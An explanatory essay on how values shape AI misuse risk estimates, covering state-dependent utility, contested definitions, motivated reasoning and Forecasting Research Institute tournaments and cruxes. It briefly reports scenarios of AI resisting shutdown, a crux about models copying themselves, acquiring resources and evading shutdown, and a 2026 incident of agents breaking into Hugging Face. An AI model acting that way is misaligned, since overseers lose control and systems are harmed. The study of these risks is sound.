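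An economist might try to measure people's beliefs by offering them bets. If someone will pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $1,000 in the event of an AI-assisted epidemic, they seem to put the chance at 0.5%. But that assumes money is worth as much to them during an epidemic as at any other time. If it would be worth only a fifth as much, because they might be ill or the shops might be shut, the same $5 implies a probability of about 2.5%. This is the problem of state-dependent utility, in which the value of a prize to a person depends on the state of the world when they receive it.

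*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) illustrates the problem with an example about dollars and yen. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy 100 yen if event A happens and 200 yen if event B happens, and one of the two must happen. Someone is indifferent between receiving $1 if A happens and $1 if B happens. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they must think A and B equally likely. But they are also indifferent between 100 yen if A happens and 200 yen if B happens, because each buys a dollar. If yen are instead worth the same to them either way, they must think A twice as likely as B, and every choice they make fits this account as well as the first.

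Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state by the value of what a person gets in it. Doubling the probability of one state and halving the value of everything in it leaves the product the same. The probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to one, which does not change the ranking of any options. Only an added assumption, such as that a dollar is worth the same in every state, picks out a single set of probabilities.

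Asking people for their probabilities directly avoids the need for that assumption. The two people above would answer 1% and 0.1%. But the problem remains, because it is hard to check whether people act on the probabilities they state. Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty by rewarding accuracy, but the reward is itself a kind of bet, and a prize for predicting a catastrophe may be worth little to a forecaster once the catastrophe is happening.

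Another approach is to ask about hypothetical choices as well as real ones. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises a result of Karni and Schmeidler, combines a person's preferences among real options with their preferences among lotteries over states and prizes. Under its assumptions, these two sets of preferences together give a unique set of probabilities for the relevant states. In the example, someone could ask both people what they would do about the 0.8-unit restriction if they knew that the added risk was exactly 0.5 points. The first would expect a loss of 0.5 units and release the model, while the second would expect a loss of 5 units and restrict it. Since they make the same real choices but different hypothetical ones, they must differ in their beliefs about the actual risk. The method assumes that people know what they would do in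 a hypothetical case, and that their preferences within each state are the same there as in real life.

### Catastrophe, misuse and safe

Estimates of Δp also depend on words whose definitions involve values. Gupta and colleagues cover attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. That leaves out an attack meant to injure 90 people, and sabotage that ruins a region's economy without hurting anyone. Neither exclusion is wrong, but each reflects a view about which harms deserve attention.

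"Misuse" raises a similar problem. A government hacker who uses AI to disable an enemy's power supply deliberately causes harm, which is misuse in the broad sense. Someone who thinks the war is just may prefer a definition that covers only unlawful attacks.

A natural reply is that people can choose a definition and then treat everything after it as a question of fact. Rudner discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that choosing a language for describing the world is a practical decision, while questions asked within that language have factual answers. W. V. Quine thought the difference was only one of degree. Forecasters can use the approach even if Quine is right, because once they agree on what counts as a casualty and when the count stops, those with opposite values can usually agree on whether an attack has caused more than 100 casualties.

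The reply fails when someone defines a word narrowly and then uses it in its ordinary sense, which is especially easy with "safe". In the dioxin dispute, some regulators treated a dose as safe if rats given it did not have significantly more cancer than the others. As Douglas points out, a study with 50 rats at each dose cannot detect a 1% rise in cancer, which would mean 10,000 extra cases among a million people. "Safe" therefore partly meant that the study was too small to show any harm. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

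Uplift can mislead in the same way if the reference point moves. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. One described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in what people can do. If each of five successive models makes novices 10% more successful than the model before it, each gain may look small, but together they make novices 61% more successful. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 measures one such gain, but not how much more successful novices are with either model than with a search engine.

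Researchers don't agree on who counts as a novice either. For biological attacks, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, whereas Reflection recruited people with no educational background in science or technology. A model might help one of these groups and not the other. Choosing between them means deciding which attackers to worry about, which depends on who is likely to attempt an attack and how much damage they could do.

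### Beliefs that follow values

Under the objections so far, a careful person could still keep beliefs and values apart, but people may also believe what suits their values without noticing. Douglas, who wants scientists to consider the consequences of error, rejects this way of reasoning. A scientist may demand more evidence for a conclusion because a mistake would be terrible, but wanting the conclusion to be true is not evidence for it.

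The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues study what they call cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans a fictional scientist with impressive credentials and varied whether he described a risk as high or low. People who valued individualism and hierarchy were much more likely to accept him as an expert on climate change if he called the risk low, while those with egalitarian and communal values were more likely to accept him if he called it high.

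Skill with numbers may not stop people's values from affecting how they read evidence. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked people to interpret a small table of results. People who were good with numbers were more likely to read the table correctly when it was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying handguns, their skill helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

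Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make a serious criticism of experiments on politically motivated reasoning in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Groups with different politics usually start with different factual beliefs, and people can reasonably judge new evidence partly by what they already believe. It is therefore hard to tell from these experiments whether a person wants a claim to be false or already had good reason to doubt it.

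A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two people agree that half of all apparent experts are reliable, that reliable experts are right 90% of the time, and that the rest are right 50% of the time. One person is 90% sure that some risk is high, and the other is 10% sure. Both then hear an apparent expert say that it is high. By Bayes' theorem, the first should now be 62% confident that the expert is reliable, and the second 26%. They disagree about the expert in the way Kahan's participants did, even though neither wants a particular answer.

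The criticism means that nobody can diagnose bias just from the fact that people who fear AI misuse also tend to favour strict rules. Some of them may have gone into biosecurity because they had already concluded that the danger was serious. But the criticism doesn't show that motivated reasoning is rare. The two people may have got their starting beliefs from groups whose values they share, in which case values affected their beliefs at an earlier stage. Kahan's results may not carry over to specialists arguing about AI, because his participants were ordinary Americans, many of them judging issues that already divided the political parties.

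### Signs that the separation has failed

How cleanly beliefs can be separated from values depends on the question. "Will novices with this model complete this laboratory task at least ten percentage points more often than novices with a search engine?" contains value judgements, such as the choice of ten points, but they are visible, and people who would have chosen differently can still agree on the answer. The separation is harder for "How much would this release add to the yearly risk of an attack with 100 casualties?" because the answer depends on many choices the forecaster makes while estimating it. Answering "Is this model safe?" requires both a belief about the risk and a threshold for acceptable risk.

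One sign that beliefs and values have not been separated is an estimate that changes with its use. An expert might put the added risk at 0.1% when the number will guide research funding and at 1% when it will decide whether to ban a model. If the expert has learned nothing in between, the larger number probably includes some caution that belongs in the threshold for a ban. Another sign is a conclusion that reverses under an equally reasonable cut-off or classification that the researchers did not report. The dioxin slides are an example, and so is a finding of "no material uplift" that depends on requiring a model to pass two comparisons instead of one.

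Double standards are easiest to catch if each side says, before a study starts, whether it would accept the method regardless of the result. Someone who praises the design and then dismisses it as worthless after an unwelcome result may have noticed a real flaw, but they should be able to explain why the flaw would have mattered just as much if the result had gone the other way.

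## How far apart are specialists and skilled forecasters?

A 2022 tournament found a wide gap between specialists and skilled forecasters over AI risk. The popular picture of worried specialists and calm forecasters comes largely from that tournament, but later surveys and the tournament's own questions about weapons fit it much less well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and epidemics, and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts on their own and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, where they read each other's forecasts, argued and revised their own. FRI gave prizes for good written arguments, so participants had a reason to persuade each other.

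Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until then, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that ran past 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. In a review of the AI results written with FRI, Hadshar explains that there is evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate over short periods, but that it is unclear whether this holds over decades.

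The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%. The medians for human extinction, which FRI defined to include any fall in the population below 5,000, were 3% and 0.38%. The expert medians come from only about 30 people.

These forecasts covered every way AI could cause a catastrophe, and much of the teams' debate was about loss of control, such as whether AI systems would resist being shut down and whether people would put them in charge of critical systems. Participants also discussed bioweapons as one possible means of catastrophe. One of the sceptics' arguments was that AI systems won't have ill intent, which doesn't address misuse by people. The gap between 12% and 2.13% is therefore little evidence of how far the two groups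 disagreed over misuse.

Some of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether and how soon very capable AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between them fell from about 9 to 6. When participants instead assumed that in at least one year by 2070 the world economy would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Fewer than 25 experts answered, so these ratios are rough.

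The groups also disagreed less about what to do than about the size of the risk. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, both gave the largest share to AI, despite a more than fivefold difference in their estimates of the risk. The superforecasters chose AI even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI as underfunded.

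### Why nobody moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if people were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions too distant for a mistake to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

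Several participants gave more ordinary explanations for the failure to converge in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another doubted that such a complicated argument could be worked through in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Both explanations could be right. The participants were forecasting events, not choosing policies, and still failed to converge, so a disagreement can last for months without being about values.

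FRI also found that people who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that their forecasts did not rest only on evidence about each subject. Temperament could explain the pattern, and so could an underlying belief, perhaps about how well societies cope with shocks.

The way FRI found its experts may have widened the gap. According to commenters on the announcement who quote the full report, about 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The commenters also point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A different sample of AI researchers might have been more or less worried.

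### Forecasts about biological weapons

The tournament's biological questions are closer to misuse because some were directly about attacks. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the medians for both groups. The events below are ordered roughly from least to most severe, and the first two rows give an expected number of attacks by 2050, not a probability.

| Event | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
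|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon attacks killing at least 1,000 people | 3.4 | 2 |
| Bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people | 0 | 0.19 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts expected 1.7 times as many attacks that kill at least 1,000 people as the superforecasters did, but the superforecasters expected more attacks that kill at least 100,000. The experts were clearly more worried only about the three larger events, where the ratio of their estimates to the superforecasters' rises from 2.6 to 3.8 and then to 100. None of these three events has to be an attack, since an engineered pathogen could also escape from a laboratory.

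Oddly, the experts' median for attacks with 100,000 deaths was zero, while their median for human extinction was 1%. Williams suggests that some people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The two medians also cover different periods, because the questions about attacks stopped at 2050. A median of zero shows only that at least half of the experts answered zero.

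The extinction estimates deserve the least weight, partly because only seven biorisk experts answered that question after the tournament. People also seem to have trouble expressing very small probabilities. In a survey of the public, FRI found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds (such as "1 in 10,000") than in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, which is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could produce a good part of a hundredfold gap.

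In their written arguments, most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, but forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to make one lethal and contagious enough. Many doubted that anyone would have much reason to use one, since guns, poisons and nuclear weapons are easier to aim. Others thought that states without nuclear weapons might want such a pathogen as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill indiscriminately.

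They also disagreed about how to count past cases, so two people who knew the same history could start from different rates. Forecasters who counted only successful attacks usually started from a historical rate of zero. Counting attempts, or cases where a group would have used a bioweapon if it could have got one, gives a higher rate.

### Which group was more accurate?

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares the groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed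 to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

Both groups underestimated how well AI would perform, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the specialists did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

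| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on how independent the four results are. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were four separate surprises, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But the results seem closer to a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, in which case the evidence favors the experts by a factor of about three.

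The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50.

FRI had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and participants' long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100 than the least accurate quarter. The tournament therefore did little to settle the dispute over long-run risk, and neither side can cite its record there as a reason for the other to give way. FRI will be able to check another batch of questions in 2030.

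### The 2026 panel

FRI has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. The panel has many more AI specialists than the tournament had, and FRI chose them because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

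The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave a slightly higher chance, 70%, and the median member of the public a much lower one, 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

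The question mixes misuse with accidents, and its threshold is far below mass harm, since one bad air crash could meet it. Respondents most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes, followed by autonomous or AI-enabled military systems. They named transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon noticeably less often. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents are not misuse, and whether a military strike counts depends on the definition. Experts and superforecasters could therefore agree on the total and still disagree about how much of it is misuse.

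FRI also asked about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. These figures are close to the 2.13% from superforecasters and 12% from AI experts in 2022. The panels differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the scenario forecasts show how large a gap can arise between people who disagree only about the pace of AI.

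Combining the two conditional forecasts into one overall risk requires a probability for each scenario. An early LEAP result of 23% for rapid progress can't be used as one because, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out, the survey had asked respondents what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone certain that progress would not be rapid could still have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". FRI revised its report.

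Cybercrime gives a clearer view of misuse, though of a less extreme kind. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Extending the 2022–2025 trend to 2031 gives about $42 billion if losses grow by the same dollar amount each year and about $87 billion if they grow by the same percentage. Both forecasts fall between these extrapolations, so a total of, say, $60 billion would not show whether AI had made much difference. The total also combines many separate crimes, including some committed without AI, so a large total would not mean that a single catastrophic attack had become more likely.

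The tenth round, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress, a difference of 1.15 million lives in that year. The extra 8 percentage points of catastrophic risk by 2100 average about 0.11 points a year. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the expected loss is at least roughly 900,000 lives a year. This comparison leaves out many other benefits and harms, and only part of the risk comes from misuse. Two people could accept all these forecasts and still disagree about whether rapid progress is worth it, because one cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average.

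### Disagreement within each group

Two groups can have similar medians while their members disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues measured disagreement among the experts in LEAP's first three rounds, which covered AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. Across the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast, and 51% came from differences between experts. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

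By contrast, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed as groups, and so did computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Someone's group is therefore of little help in predicting their forecast. For example, the median forecast for a harmful AI event was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If each group's answers followed a bell curve around its median with a standard deviation of 20 points, a random superforecaster would give a higher number than a random expert only about 61% of the time. If the groups were also the same size, the difference between them would account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

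There is less evidence on misuse itself, but it supports the same conclusion. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six specialists and five superforecasters estimated how many people a year would die in epidemics started by lone attackers. The two groups' medians were similar, and everyone was highly uncertain. In the 2022 tournament, teams noted that individual forecasts of which countries would have bioweapons programmes varied widely.

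The AI experts in that tournament also disagreed with one another. The five who did best at reciprocal scoring gave a median forecast of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the median for all AI experts and not much above the 1.82% of the best-scoring superforecasters. But five is a very small sample, and the scoring may favour moderate views. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own forecast is near the middle will find the middle easier to predict.

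Much wider gaps appear when researchers choose people because they disagree. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project, the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The 22 participants came from the two ends of the debate, so these figures exaggerate the gap between a typical expert and a typical superforecaster.

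## What happened when people who disagreed searched for cruxes together?

In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted to know what evidence would bring the sceptical and concerned participants closer to agreement. Months of argument in the 2022 tournament had changed few minds. This time FRI asked people to look for cruxes together using adversarial collaboration, a method from psychology in which opponents jointly design a test and agree beforehand on what its possible results would mean.

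### Kahneman's method

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the method its name. He thought the usual academic exchange of critiques and replies mostly wasted effort, so he tried working with his critics instead. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes one attempt.

The dispute was about a puzzle in which people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda. Ralph Hertwig thought some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, and that clearer wording would remove the mistake. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

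They ran three experiments, in which separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. In the first, students gave an average of 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's clearer wording of "feminist bank tellers", so they still made the mistake. For the second, Hertwig proposed removing an unrelated occupation that students had also been judging. The averages were then nearly equal, at 21.4 and 21.8, as he had predicted. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically about a description when they see it alone, so the third experiment added five other descriptions for students to rank. Students made the mistake again, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8.

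Each man had found conditions that suited his theory, and neither gave it up. Mellers and her co-authors still count the collaboration as a success because it produced surprising results and new hypotheses to test. Under their protocol, both sides name results that would change their minds at least a little, and the arbiter writes these down so that nobody can misremember them. Both sides are also told to expect the first study to be inconclusive, and each gets a further experiment.

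In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman said, "People don't change their minds." *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a study of scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations, found that they usually understood the problem better afterward, but that neither side had clearly won. These findings probably make the method look more successful than it is, because the study left out projects that collapsed.

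Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, of the University of Pennsylvania, have since promoted the method as a remedy for bias in the social sciences. The version Tetlock helped bring to AI also requires each side to show that it can describe the other's position fairly. Kahneman and Hertwig could run another experiment whenever they disagreed about the last one, but no experiment can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. FRI's participants therefore had to predict how future evidence would change their minds.

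### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. In the tournament, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI expected the 11 concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

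An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The participants' main task was to find questions whose answers, usually available by 2030, would most change their estimates of this risk.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and developed four into fuller questions that took about an hour.

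For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. FRI used those two answers and the person's overall estimate to calculate the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The other side's arguments accounted for little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

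Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of movement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely resembled what the opponents wrote. The concerned participants knew, for instance, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The sceptics knew that their opponents thought AI's goals would be hard to control and that commercial pressure would make companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that understanding a case deeply may take more than being able to summarise it, and some participants did complain that the other group had misunderstood them.

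The groups disagreed much more about timing. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group gave these a 35% chance before 2100 and the sceptics 7.6%, but over the next thousand years the figures were 40% and 30%. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the thousand-year figures may reflect shared uncertainty more than shared beliefs. But if the sceptics do expect most of the danger after 2100, they were never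 likely to learn much about it from events before 2030.

### How much would one answer teach one person?

FRI compared the questions by their value of information (VOI), which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. A question has a high VOI if the person is unsure of the answer and would give clearly different estimates of the risk depending on the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an invented forecaster, Alice. She puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, U, at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which is the possible crux, C. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of U to 28%. If it does not, she must lower it to about 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out at her present one:

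0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

The next step is to measure the size of each change. FRI used logarithmic scoring, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose C happens and 28% is then the right estimate. By using it in place of 20%, Alice improves her expected score by

0.28 × log₁₀(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log₁₀(0.72/0.80) ≈ 0.00797.

If C does not happen, the same calculation with 15.7% and 84.3% gives about 0.00266. VOI is the average of the two improvements, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each is:

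0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI compared it with the most Alice could learn. If an infallible oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, her expected gain would be −0.2 × log₁₀ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₁₀ 0.8, or about 0.217. Her expected gain from the question about copying and shutdown is therefore 2.08% of that maximum.

A low score does not always mean a useless question. For example, a question that would move someone from 20% to either 28% or 15.7% scores only about 2% of the maximum. The best 2030 question for the concerned group as a whole scored 2.43%, and the best for the sceptics scored 1.15%. When FRI instead picked the best question for each individual, the median scores were 5.29% for the concerned group and 9.53% for the sceptics.

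The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they could expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than 0.1%. So a sceptic who expects their estimate to change very little by 2030 is not necessarily closed-minded.

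### Would the answer bring two people closer?

Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree just as much. FRI therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much their disagreement should be expected to shrink when they learn the answer. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, while one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, meaning the answer should be expected to increase their disagreement.

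The gap is again in logarithmic scores. It adds together what each person would expect to gain by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. If the two estimates are a and b, this sum simplifies to

D = (a − b) × [log₁₀(a/(1−a)) − log₁₀(b/(1−b))].

VOD is today's D minus the average D after the answer is known. Calculating that average requires a probability for the crux, which two people will often disagree about too. FRI converts their probabilities to odds and takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together.

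The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to close the most disagreement.

In one middling pair, whom the report gives the aliases Blake and Yael, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR finds the capabilities, their estimates move to 0.22% and 30.5%, and D rises from 0.493 to 0.696. If it does not, their estimates move to 0.196% and 19.4%, and D falls to 0.401. Blake thought a positive finding was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely, which combine to 22.2%. The expected D is therefore about 0.466, roughly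 5% lower than the current value.

The expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5.35% reduction in D directly to the 22.7 points.) Most of the convergence comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If METR finds the capabilities, Blake's estimate hardly changes and the two end up further apart. The 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face is relevant to this question, but the answer is yes only if an evaluator concludes that models can do all three things.

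The groups gave very different probabilities for the METR finding, with medians of 25% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics, but this difference seems to explain little of their disagreement about the risk. We can check this with a version of the swap test applied earlier to Ana and Ben. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% after a positive finding and 0.10% after a negative one. If sceptics kept these two estimates but adopted the concerned group's 25% for the finding, their overall estimate would rise only to about 0.33%. If the concerned adopted the sceptics' 1%, their overall estimate would be about 22.8%. Group medians are a crude substitute for real people, but the gap hardly changes in either case, because the groups mainly disagree about how dangerous the world would be whether the finding was positive or negative.

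The 22 people lacked a nearly perfect convergent crux, which the report illustrates with an invented example. Alice now puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think it would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and close to zero if it did not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, because if they did they would already disagree less. That is not necessarily true, since people can disagree about the question itself, as Alice and Bob do, but it describes these 22 people fairly well.

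FRI found that explosive growth was one of the stronger divergent cruxes. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. More accurate measurements of growth would not settle this disagreement, because some argued that only controllable AI could be that useful, while others argued that AI useful enough to transform the economy would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

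### Whose opinion counts as evidence?

The table gives median forecasts for six of the questions. "Risk" is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's forecasts.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
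| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
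| Cyberattacks | 20% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For both groups, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most from five researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers completely, which made the question about them the strongest divergent crux. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters, who would also have some influence on the concerned group, though much less than the alignment researchers would.

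Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were just planning to follow the crowd. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you as well. That is a sensible way to use other people's opinions, but it gives a government very little to investigate because it doesn't identify the evidence that would change anyone's mind. It also means that a finding endorsed only by alignment researchers may have no effect on sceptics, however good it is.

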